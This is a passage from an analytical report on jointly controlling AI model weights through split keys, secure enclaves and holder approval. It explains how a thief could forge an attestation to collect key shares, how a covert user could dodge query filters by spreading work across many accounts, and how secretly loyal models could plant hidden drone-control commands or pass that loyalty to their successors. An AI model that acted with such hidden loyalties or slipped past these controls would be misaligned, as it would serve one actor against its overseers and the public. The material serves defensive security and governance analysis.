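When the whole model runs in an enclave, its weights spend most of their time in the AI chip's own memory, and researchers disagree about whether the newest chips encrypt that memory. Chrapek and colleagues say that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation does. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) say that both Hopper and Blackwell leave the weights in plaintext and rely on access controls to keep others from reading them. Until NVIDIA publicly clarifies this, it is safer for holders to assume that the memory isn't encrypted.

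Reading the memory would still be difficult because it is inside the same package as the chip, and Gu and colleagues note that probing it carries a high risk of destroying the hardware. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its guarantees. The risk would discourage a thief with one stolen chip much more than a company with 100,000 chips, which could afford to ruin several while learning how to probe the memory.

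Gu and colleagues also studied the traffic between the processor and an H100 chip. They found that the host could see some details about commands and estimate the size of some memory transfers, but they didn't extract any weights. They couldn't assess the path that ordinary AI computations use, because NVIDIA keeps the software for it closed.

On Blackwell B300 servers, the host runs the software that manages the links between chips, and outsiders can't fully check this software either. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can verify that the links are working, but not which management program is running or how it has set up the routes. The chips encrypt what they send over these links, so this doesn't necessarily expose the weights, but the holders would be relying on software that attestation doesn't cover.

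### How three honest holders can lose the key

In the 3-of-5 release described earlier, each holder checks the attestation before sending its share. A thief who has copied the encrypted weights can defeat this check by buying a server of the approved type and extracting its signing key. The thief then sends the holders a report that names the approved program and contains all five challenges and a transport key made on the thief's laptop. The signature is valid because the signing key is genuine, and the holders cannot tell from the report that the signing key has left the chip. Three honest holders send their shares, and the thief combines them.

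TEE.fail requires physical access only to a server whose attestation the holders would accept, and the thief can own that server. The thief can therefore meet the threshold without corrupting any holder or going near the operator's data centre.

Adding holders does little to reduce this risk. If there is a 5% chance that someone forges an attestation, the thief's 0.9% chance in the earlier 3-of-5 example rises to 5.8%. A 5-of-9 threshold would lower it only to 5.1%. Automatic brokers increase the risk, because a person might question a request from an unfamiliar machine at three in the morning.

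A holder can receive a genuine attestation and still send its share to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a genuine enclave. The group tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The protocol checks a server's software but not its location. The flaw affected the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

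### Holders that nobody appointed

Chip makers have more power over the weights than any one holder, though the holders' agreement may not mention them. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA signed the root certificate used to authenticate its chips. It also signs the firmware and runs the service that checks whether a certificate is still valid. Intel has a similar position for its processors. Chuang and colleagues found that attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a single program signed by Intel. Someone who controlled a maker's root key could certify a chip that doesn't exist.

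Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all based in the United States, so a group that recruits holders from five countries could still depend on companies subject to one government. A system that requires attestations from both Intel and NVIDIA can be broken when only Intel's fails, as TEE.fail showed with a forged Intel attestation.

Whoever signs firmware can change how the hardware protects an enclave, and a mistake in checking the signatures lets others do the same. In February 2025, Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. An attacker could load malicious microcode underneath SEV-SNP, as Unmitigated Risk recounts. The people who build the approved program have similar power unless every holder can reproduce the build.

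### What the makers have fixed

Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks very differently from software attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the attack applies to its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, and says such attacks remain out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. For Mior and Skyfall, however, AMD released low-level updates dated 12 August 2026. The Hacker News reports that AMD planned to send server makers the wider firmware updates in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Until those updates reach the operator's machines, holders should probably not release a key to an affected AMD server.

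Better memory encryption would remove the cause of several physical attacks. It would have to produce a different ciphertext each time the same data is written, and detect when old data has been substituted for current data, without slowing down a terabyte of memory too much. Chuang and colleagues consider this an open research problem. Intel told them that it couldn't change the encryption on existing processors through a microcode update, so today's servers are likely to stay vulnerable for as long as they are used.

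Makers can also revoke the certificate of a compromised chip, but first someone has to identify the chip, and a thief who extracts a key from a privately owned server has no reason to report it. Revoking every processor vulnerable to TEE.fail would shut down a large part of the confidential computing industry, and would not protect shares that the holders had already sent.

### Guarding the machines

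Holders can protect themselves against much of this by accepting attestations only from particular processors in places they trust. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting lists of approved processors or checks on a server's location. The approach suits joint control even better than it suits those services, because a group running a few copies of a model needs only a few machines and can record the identity of each, which would make a key from the thief's own server useless.

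The listed machines still need guarding, including against their operator, so the holders would need their own inspectors, seals and cameras, or a site that none of them controls. Occasional visits are not enough, because someone can install an interposer in minutes and then carry out the rest of the attack through software. Inspectors would also have to examine the machines on arrival, in case someone tampered with them in transit.

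RAND's security levels for model weights indicate the effort involved. Level 4 is meant to stop most routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 is meant to stop most of their top-priority ones. But a company can meet a standard for protection against outside attackers while its own head still controls the guards. Joint control would require the people who run the site's security to answer to the holders.

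A tamper-responsive housing relies less on guards. It erases the keys inside when its sensors detect someone opening or drilling into it. Banks already protect their keys with small devices of this kind, but an AI server is much larger, produces far more heat and needs regular repairs. Each repair or false alarm would wipe the weights from the machine, and three holders would have to release the key again. The housing also wouldn't stop a software attack such as Mior.

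### Combining enclaves from different makers

A group could avoid depending on one maker by running multi-party computation between enclaves from different makers. A machine with an Intel processor and another with an AMD processor would each hold a random-looking share of every weight. Someone who broke the Intel enclave or forged its attestation would get only one share, which alone reveals nothing about the weights. A rebellious operator would have to defeat both enclaves, and a government with one maker's root key would still have to defeat the other maker's enclave.

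How much this helps depends on how separate the machines are. TEE.fail and DDRop both work against Intel and AMD, so an operator with access to both machines could attack each in turn. The machines should therefore be at different sites and run by different operators, which brings back the long network delays of multi-party computation.

Dividing the layers between the two enclaves would be far quicker than secret sharing. The Intel machine could run the first half of the model and the AMD machine the second half, both at nearly normal speed. Breaking one enclave would expose half the layers in plaintext, and the attacker would have to retrain the rest. This protects the weights less well than secret sharing, but it would be practical for a group that wanted to use its model every day.

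## Why one decryption or leak cannot be undone

Splitting keys, computing on shares and locking weights in enclaves protect only the copies of a model that are inside the scheme. A single readable copy outside it ends the protection for good, for four reasons:

1. Plaintext weights are enough to run the model, without any key, share or signature.
2. Copying costs almost nothing. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link, and the original stays exactly as it was.
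3. Nobody can prove that every copy is gone. A computer can prove that it has a file by answering questions about the contents, but no test can rule out another copy on a disk in somebody's drawer.
4. New keys protect only encrypted copies. The holders can encrypt the weights again, refresh their shares or replace every member of the group, and the readable copy will still work.

Police might occasionally stop a leak, for example by arresting an employee who still has a disk with the only leaked copy. Even then, the holders would have to take the employee's word that there were no other copies.

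A chip licence has to be renewed, whereas leaked weights keep working without further action by anyone. Under the offline licensing that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, a chip can do only a set amount of computation before its user needs a new licence. A regulator can refuse to renew it if the chip has turned up in a banned country or with a banned owner. A mistake by the regulator lasts only until the next renewal, and if the regulator does nothing, the chip stops. The licence can expire because it applies to a physical chip, which nobody can duplicate by copying a file. Weights can have an expiry date only while they stay inside hardware that enforces it, as in the Weight Custody Manifest.

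### Leaks so far

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but the files kept circulating, and within days programmers were running the smallest version on laptops.

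The French company Mistral lost control of a model with 70 billion weights in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it to the hosting site Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model. A watermark can help a company find out who leaked a copy, but it doesn't undo the leak. Users soon converted the compressed file into a format better suited to further training.

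In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders and doesn't seem to have considered the model especially dangerous. The leaks are therefore weak evidence of how often well-guarded weights get out, but better evidence that a developer can do little once they have.

As of December 2025, no theft from an AI company's data centre had been publicly confirmed. This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief who wants to use a model in secret has no reason to publish it, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer to keep quiet.

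### Copies that the holders don't control

By the time a developer splits the key, it usually has many readable copies of the model, and it makes more as it works.

| Copy | Why it exists | Why it is a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Training software saves the model regularly, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work | The last few are nearly as good as the final model, and those from before safety training don't refuse harmful requests |
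| Backups | They protect against fires, faults and mistakes | They are often at another site with different staff, and people forget about them |
| Fine-tuned versions | Developers adapt a model to new products and customers | Each version has nearly all of the original's abilities |
| Compressed versions | They need less memory and run faster | They are easier to steal: at four bits each, a trillion weights take up half a terabyte |
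| Debugging files | Engineers save the contents of memory when a program crashes | They can contain weights without anyone having labelled them that way |
| Research copies | Researchers and outside testers study how the model works | They may be on many machines, in several organisations |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may defeat an enclave's confidentiality. Their design covers only inference and leaves out training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings, which together produce most of the copies in the table.

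Suppose each place with a readable copy has a 5% chance of leaking it in any given year, independently of the others. The figure is only an assumption, since nobody has the data to estimate it. The chance that a single location stays safe for ten years is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

and for four locations it is

0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13

The table shows how this changes over a shorter period, and with a much lower yearly risk.

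| Locations with a readable copy | Safe for 2 years (5% yearly risk) | Safe for 10 years (5%) | Safe for 10 years (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 36% | 82% |
| 4 | 66% | 13% | 67% |
| 8 | 44% | 1.7% | 45% |

A thief needs several key shares but only one readable copy, so extra copies make the model less safe, while extra key holders usually make it safer. In the earlier example, a thief had a 0.9% chance of getting the key under a 3-of-5 scheme and 0.09% under a 5-of-9 scheme. If those figures also cover ten years, switching to the 5-of-9 scheme while four readable copies exist raises the chance that the model stays safe from 12.7% to 12.8%. Securely deleting one of the four copies raises it to about 21%.

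The holders could require the developer to list every copy, hire auditors to search its storage systems, and reward employees who report copies that aren't on the list. These steps would probably find most of the forgotten copies, but they are much less likely to find one that the head of the company has hidden, because it could be stored on a single disk in a safe.

### Encrypting the weights from the start of training

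The most thorough remedy is for the developer never to have plaintext weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest as an option for the most dangerous models. They cite advice from RAND that the enclave should generate and store the encryption key itself, and that auditors should check that the program inside the enclave doesn't leak the weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security measures, recommends protecting weights cryptographically both while the developer is generating them and in storage.

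In a training run of this kind, the weights would start as random numbers inside enclaves. The hardware would adjust the weights after each batch of examples and encrypt anything that left the enclaves, including checkpoints and backups. Engineers would see only what the approved program reported, such as error rates and test scores. At the end of the run, the enclaves could split the encryption key, which no person would have seen, among the holders.

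Model locking would build this protection into the chips. In the version that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, a secure processor controls everything that enters or leaves an AI chip, and encrypts any part of the weights that leaves. Researchers can train and test the model, but nobody can use it elsewhere until an oversight body grants a key. Governments would have to require such chips for large or risky training runs, and send auditors to check that developers were using them. In September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues cited an estimate that the technology was one to five years away.

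They also concede that locking doesn't stop the developer itself from misusing the model, since it could still run the model in its own data centre. To prevent that, the holders would have to control which programs the enclaves accept, during training as well as afterwards. Researchers use the model whenever they test it partway through training, and a program that lets them run any test they like also lets them do other work with it.

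Locking comes too late for models that developers have already trained in plaintext. Developers also like to build on earlier models to save money. If a locked training run starts from a plaintext model, the developer still has that readable model, which may contain most of the same knowledge.

A developer could also train the same model again without the lock, because it would still have the data, code and chips. But that would cost about as much as the first run, and inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing a second run of that size but almost no chance of noticing a copied file. The added cost and risk of detection are probably the main benefit of encrypting from the start, though encryption can't rule out an unlocked copy.

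The protection also has to work on every machine in the run. Training can use thousands of servers, and if they all share one key, an attacker who breaks into any of them can decrypt the whole model. Giving each machine a separate key for its own part of the weights would limit the damage. Safety researchers often need to examine a model's weights and activations to look for hidden flaws, so the holders would have to approve a program for each new kind of experiment and make sure its results didn't give away the weights.

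Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that a locked model appearing in public without permission would be a clear breach. If someone used an unlocked copy privately, the holders would get no such warning.

### Imitating the model from its answers

Someone who never gets the weights can still copy many of a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. AI companies do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Encrypting the weights can't prevent distillation, because a model is useful only if somebody can read its outputs.

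Most public accusations of copying in 2026 concerned distillation. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may help explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. Anthropic added that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

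AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a June letter in which the company accused a fourth Chinese firm, Alibaba, of the largest known attack of this kind on its models. The headline of Tom's Hardware's September article *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* put the number of queries involving Alibaba at 151 million.

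The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that month. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes campaigns since at least late 2024 against models from several American developers. According to the agencies, the companies used resellers to hide where requests came from, switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked them, and extracted the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their answers. The agencies concluded that this made developing a leading model much faster and cheaper.

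In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) responds to the accusation against Alibaba. It quotes Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Both sides agree that AI companies commonly use distillation, and anyone with enough of a model's answers could try it, so the holders of a shared model face much the same risk whether or not the campaigns were legitimate.

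Holders can reduce the risk by capping the number of answers. If an enclave's program allows 1,000 requests a day, collecting 16 million answers takes about 44 years. With multi-party computation, two holders would need nearly 100,000 years to produce that many at Sigma's projected 53 hours for a 500-token answer. But the developer of a popular commercial model has to serve millions of people every day, so it can't cap the whole service this tightly. The US agencies instead advise companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers that suspected imitators receive.

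These measures do little to restrain a developer that served the model to the public before joint control began. It may have stored billions of answers, and can train an imitation on them without making any new requests. The imitation would probably be weaker than the original, but the developer also has the training data, the staff and the experience from building the first model. A group that wants to restrain the developer would therefore have to deal with the stored answers as well as the stored weights.

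### Encrypted copies that become readable later

The holders can't update an encrypted copy that a thief already has, so the original encryption has to withstand every attack that anyone discovers for as long as the model is worth stealing.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected methods. They said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

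These details suggest, but don't prove, that the weaknesses are in older public-key methods, which the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. If so, a thief who has stored the encrypted weights and an AES key encrypted with the holders' joint public key might not have to wait for a quantum computer to decrypt the weights.

Shamir's scheme doesn't store the AES key under a public key, but the shares still have to reach the holders and later an enclave. If either transfer relies on a weak public-key method, someone who records the traffic could read the shares years later. Delivering the shares to the holders by hand and using a post-quantum transport key to send them to the enclave would remove most of this risk.

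AES itself looks much safer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack on a weakened form of AES. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the attack works on AES-128 reduced to seven rounds of scrambling. Full AES-128 has ten rounds and AES-256 has fourteen, so the attack is far from a practical threat. It is still a reason to choose AES-256 for a secret that may have to last for decades.

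Anthropic's other July result was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was evaluating as a possible post-quantum standard. A broken signature scheme usually does less lasting harm than a broken cipher. Holders who signed approvals with HAWK could switch to another scheme and reject any new HAWK signatures, but they can't replace the cipher on a stolen copy of the weights.

The encrypted file is therefore worth guarding too. Leaving it on a public server saves a little money, but anyone could copy it and decrypt it later if the cipher is broken. Truly random shares of the weights, like those in some forms of multi-party computation, don't have this weakness because they don't depend on a cipher.

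### Whether a leaked model stays dangerous

The effects of a leak may fade even if the leak can't be undone. AI improves so quickly that a model few people can match today may be unremarkable in two years. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. If the same held for a stolen model, the thief's advantage over the public would last about a year.

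This is a good argument about commercial secrets. If a model needs protection for only two years, four readable copies with a 5% yearly risk each have a 66% chance of all staying safe, compared with 13% over ten years. But it is also an argument against joint control, since the locked model would lose its importance just as quickly. And some abilities remain dangerous even after they become common. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon will be as useful for that in five years as it is now, unless governments have improved their defences by then.

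Running a leaked model also takes hardware. This limits a thief with a single server but hardly hinders a government or the head of a large AI company, because they already have data centres.

For everyone else, the obstacle is shrinking. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, work that costs a million dollars today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two.

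That estimate overstates how quickly a leaked model gets cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching each score over time, which usually meant switching to a newer, more efficient model. A leaked model is a fixed file, which better chips, software and compression make cheaper to run, but by their comparison the price of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing power. They also found that the decline slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to less than fivefold two years later. However, a thief with the plaintext weights can distil them into a smaller model and so benefit from some newer methods.

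Market prices have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates from more than 21,000 posted prices that the price of AI of a given quality fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models reason at greater length and use more tokens. These findings are compatible with the faster decline, which tracks the cheapest way to pass a test rather than what sellers charge. Together, they suggest that hardware will soon be a weak barrier to asking a leaked model a few thousand technical questions, but may remain a substantial barrier to using it to do the work of a large organisation.

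Cheaper AI therefore makes a leak less important where other models can soon do the same things at low cost. Where they can't, it makes a lack of hardware less likely to stop people from running the leaked weights. The holders have most to fear from a leak when their model can do something dangerous that no public model can, which is also when they have the strongest reason to lock it.

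## Whether joint control of the weights would stop one actor from misusing a model

Many supporters of joint control want it to keep one person, or a small group, from using a powerful model against everyone else. Their case depends on four claims:

1. A small group could use a leading AI model to seize power.
2. It would need that particular model, because no other would do nearly as well.
3. The model can't run without a quorum of the holders.
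4. The holders can tell a dangerous use from an ordinary one, and will refuse it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of the danger of one actor misusing a model. The report is from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its main recommendations don't include splitting the weights or their key among outside parties, but some are similar. Davidson and colleagues want security that can stop even senior executives, and suggest that using a model without trained refusals might require permission from several people.

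A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), does split the weights. It imagines nine founding countries, led by the United States, jointly building AI that can do nearly all human work. Each country would hold part of the encrypted weights, "if technically feasible", and two thirds of the countries would have to agree to decrypt them, so any four could block it. The split is meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the project has succeeded.

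### How AI could help a small group seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check by replacing them. They are considering systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and think a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. A plotter wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

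Some of the coup scenarios that Davidson and colleagues describe don't need robot soldiers, so a model might help with a coup even though its advice can't put troops on the streets. Coups often succeed because officers believe the coup has already succeeded, and someone who hacked an army's communications could create that impression. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that AI was still too limited to help much with a coup, but it has improved a great deal since then. The danger seems real enough to plan for, though joint control would block only some of the routes to a coup.

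| Route to power in the coup report | What joint control of the weights could do |
|---|---|
| An army deploys AI weapons that put one leader's orders above the law | Little after the holders have approved the deployment |
| A developer builds hidden loyalty into military AI | Little, because each approved use looks legitimate |
| A small group hacks military AI systems | Deny the group the best hacking model |
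| A company or official secretly builds an automated army | Deny them the model that designs the weapons and runs the factories |
| A leader dismantles checks on their power, or stages a conventional coup | Deny them the best adviser, if the holders recognise what the advice is for |

### Whether another model would do

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without permission. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general ability. The gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

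Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the measure. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer gap is probably the better guide to new tasks. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months as of October 2026.

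The largest open model is also capable. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Its trained refusals would not long delay someone who wanted to misuse it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites findings by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards in minutes.

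Joint control of a better model's weights would not stop someone from misusing an open-weight model, and for some crimes a model that is six months old is good enough. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Seizing power is different because the plotter has to overcome opponents. If everybody can use the same model, the government, the courts and rival companies can use it to defend themselves, so an open model gives the plotter no advantage unless they have far more chips to run it on. Published estimates of how far open models trail released ones also understate the lead of a secret model. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models trail released ones by four months, a plotter with access to the secret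 model is seven months ahead of the public. Davidson and colleagues expect a few months to matter much more once AI speeds up AI research.

The developer itself has better substitutes for the locked model. It could retrain the model outside the scheme, continue training an unlocked older version, or wait for the next model. A company that releases several models a year will soon have a successor, and its head can use that before the holders get their shares. A scheme that covers only one model therefore restrains the developer for a few months at most.

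Forethought's international proposal deals with this by having members ban training leading models outside the project. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise take place, to keep well ahead of everyone else. This would make the locked model much harder to replace, but also much more dangerous if the lock failed.

### Running the model without a quorum

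The holders' veto works only if there is no unencrypted copy of the weights elsewhere, the enclave can't be deceived or broken, and no one person has influence over a quorum of holders. A thief, a company's head and a head of state would have very different chances of getting round the veto. A head of state may be able to order domestic holders to cooperate, replace officials who refuse, and send police to the data centre.

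Holders in other countries are harder to coerce, which is a good reason to include them. The international proposal also gives every founding member's leadership access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. A kill switch can stop a machine that already has the key, unless the soldiers around the building have disconnected the switch.

Security this strong doesn't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. Joint control would be useful sooner against the head of a company whose government is still willing to enforce the law.

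Joint control could make things worse if someone gets around it. Davidson and colleagues warn that if nobody may use a model, whoever defeats its protections could become the only person with access. They recommend sharing most AI abilities widely so that people can check one another, and sharing dangerous ones with at least several independent bodies. Holders of a locked model should therefore let auditors, opposition politicians and the defenders of important computer systems use it under supervision.

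### What the holders approve

Whether the holders recognise a dangerous use depends on what they approve. They could approve each release of the key, each session, each query, or a written policy that a program applies for them.

| Unit of approval | What one approval covers | What the holders can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Key release | Everything the machine does until the permission ends | The operator and the approved program |
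| Session | One user's work on a stated task, up to a limit | Whether the stated task is acceptable |
| Query | One prompt and its answer | The request, if they can read it |
| Written policy | Every request that the program accepts | The rules, but not how people will try to get round them |

If the key holders approve a release that lasts a month, that one decision covers every query the model answers in that time. A service that handles 20 queries a second answers about 1.7 million a day, or 52 million a month.

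Approving every query sounds much safer, but people can do it only for a model that gets little use. If reading a query takes one minute and a model gets 1.7 million queries a day, each holder would need more than 4,000 people reading for seven hours a day. A sealed model that gets 1,000 queries a day would need two or three readers per holder.

OpenMined suggests having enough reviewers, or automating enough of the review, to make approval seem instantaneous. In one of its examples, any two participants out of millions can approve a use, and OpenMined concedes that refusals would then almost never happen. That might suit a harmless model, but it would let someone misuse a dangerous one with the help of a single accomplice.

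Holders who read the queries would see private information, because people tell AI models about their illnesses, business plans and political views. If a holder is a government agency, a scheme meant to prevent a seizure of power could give that agency a record of what millions of citizens tell the model. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, because each new overseer is another party that might misuse what it learns. If the queries stay hidden, however, the holders cannot tell what uses they are approving.

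A program inside the enclave could read the queries and report to the holders only whether each one passed an agreed test. Bluemke and colleagues describe methods that let an auditor confirm that such a test ran correctly without learning anything else. This is probably the best arrangement for a busy service, but the holders depend on the test. Some patterns of misuse appear only over many sessions, and many steps towards a coup look innocent. Davidson and colleagues point out that planning a takeover can resemble lobbying, and that finding a flaw in a computer system is also the first step in fixing it.

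Session approval seems the most useful compromise for sensitive work. A holder might approve "three engineers, two weeks, up to 50,000 queries, to find flaws in the company's payment software". Reviewers can then compare the logs with that description, and one approval can cover an AI agent that makes thousands of calls to finish a task.

The holders also have to be willing to refuse. Under OpenMined's two-of-three proposal, the company and the regulator can outvote the ethics committee. If the regulator answers to a president who wants to stay in power, those two may approve the misuse that joint control is meant to prevent. Refusing is hardest in a war or other emergency, when a leader can say that people will die if the holders delay.

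The voting rules in the international proposal have a similar weakness. Releasing weights or deploying a model would require a two-thirds majority, including two thirds of the founding members. Most other decisions would require a simple majority, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. The United States could presumably approve a new use of an already deployed model alone, unless the rules counted that use as a new deployment.

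### A routine release with a covert purpose

Suppose the head of an AI company asks for a 30-day key release to serve customers. The request is genuine, and three of the five key holders agree. The approved program answers any query the company signs. The head then uses the loaded model to look for flaws in the army's communications network, sending 250 queries a day for 20 days. Those 5,000 queries are about 0.01% of the month's traffic.

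If the holders approve only key releases, they do not notice the misuse, because the attestation is correct, the right program is running, and the extra traffic is within normal daily variation.

If the key holders must approve each session, a head who wants to misuse the model has to hide the work inside an approved session or lie about what it is. A log of times, accounts and answer lengths might expose the misuse, because a customer service account doesn't usually receive 40 pages of code. But the same log would look normal if the session had been approved for "security testing". To detect misuse there, the holders would need to see the queries or have a program check which systems the queries concern.

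If each query needed approval, a careful reviewer would stop a request that named the army's network. But the head would probably remove the name, split the work into small technical questions, and present them as tests of the company's own equipment. A reviewer who saw one question at a time might approve them all.

Suppose a filter checks every query and flags 10% of the covert ones but only 0.1% of the ordinary ones. Each day it would flag about 25 covert queries and 1,700 ordinary ones. Reviewers who checked these in random order would find only about one covert query in every 70, and each of those might look harmless.

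Sorting the flags by account makes the plot much easier to detect. An ordinary account that sends 250 queries a day would get one flag every four days, while the head's account would get 25 a day. To avoid this, the head could spread the work over 250 accounts that each send one query a day. The holders therefore need to know that different accounts belong to different people, and someone besides the company that creates the accounts has to check.

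The key holders would most likely notice misuse if they received logs of the queries, or at least the filter's flags, grouped by verified user and task. These records would have to reach them before the company could edit or delete anything. The head of the company or government will also ask for exceptions. Davidson and colleagues expect chief executives to demand unmonitored access, citing reasons such as productivity or legal liability, and heads of state to cite national security. One exempt account would be enough to carry out the whole plan for misusing the model.

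Reviewers have to notice misuse early enough to stop it. If they look at the logs once a week, the head has sent 1,750 of the 5,000 queries by the first review. If the holders can stop the model that day, the plan is about a third complete. If they have to wait until the 30-day permission runs out, the head will have finished ten days earlier. Davidson and colleagues note that review after the fact helps mainly when a plotter needs many bad answers from a model. They warn that a single bad answer from AI that controls weapons could be catastrophic.

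### Models with hidden loyalties

All of this assumes that the danger comes from the request, but the model itself could be dangerous. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing that it is doing so. The trigger can range from a fixed phrase to the model's own judgement of the situation, and the resulting behaviour can range from one planned action to whatever the model thinks will help that actor.

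Suppose the five holders read and approve a request to write control software for military drones. The army wants the software for a lawful purpose, and nobody has lied to the holders. If the model is secretly loyal to the head of the developer, it can add a hidden command that gives that person control of the drones. The holders would then have helped that person gain control, even though they followed every rule.

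Crude forms of secret loyalty already exist in AI models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that auditors miss if they see only the model's answers. It also cites a leading public model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a post about Forethought's agenda, describes narrow loyalties as feasible but leaves open whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when and how to act.

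Deeper access to a model helps auditors find hidden objectives. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model failed. Auditors of a jointly held model should therefore get the training records and supervised access to its internal workings. Holders who refused this access to protect the weights would make a hidden loyalty harder to discover.

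Joint control can help after an audit, because an enclave that accepts only the audited weights stops anyone from secretly substituting a disloyal version. *Secretly loyal AIs* recommends requiring several parties to authorise important updates and keeping logs that nobody can alter. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* extends the concern to secret changes in training data and training infrastructure. Holders who become involved only once the file is finished can't rule out such changes.

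The risk also passes from one model to the next. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive who orders AI systems to make their successors secretly loyal, until no human developer knows how the loyalty got there. A holder would see nothing odd in a request to "prepare training data for the next model". To catch this, the holders would have to send the resulting data and code to auditors, who couldn't safely rely on the same developer's AI to check them.

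### Two signatures inside one company

Developers already use a limited form of shared control. In 2024 OpenAI described an internal system in which staff needed approval from several people to access storage containing model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among its new security controls. Under its policy at the time, this level of security was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

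These rules make it harder for a single employee, or a thief with one employee's password, to copy a model. They mostly govern access to the file, not how people use the model. The two approvers also work for the same company. Its head can promote them, dismiss them, or change the rule, and so may effectively control both approvals.

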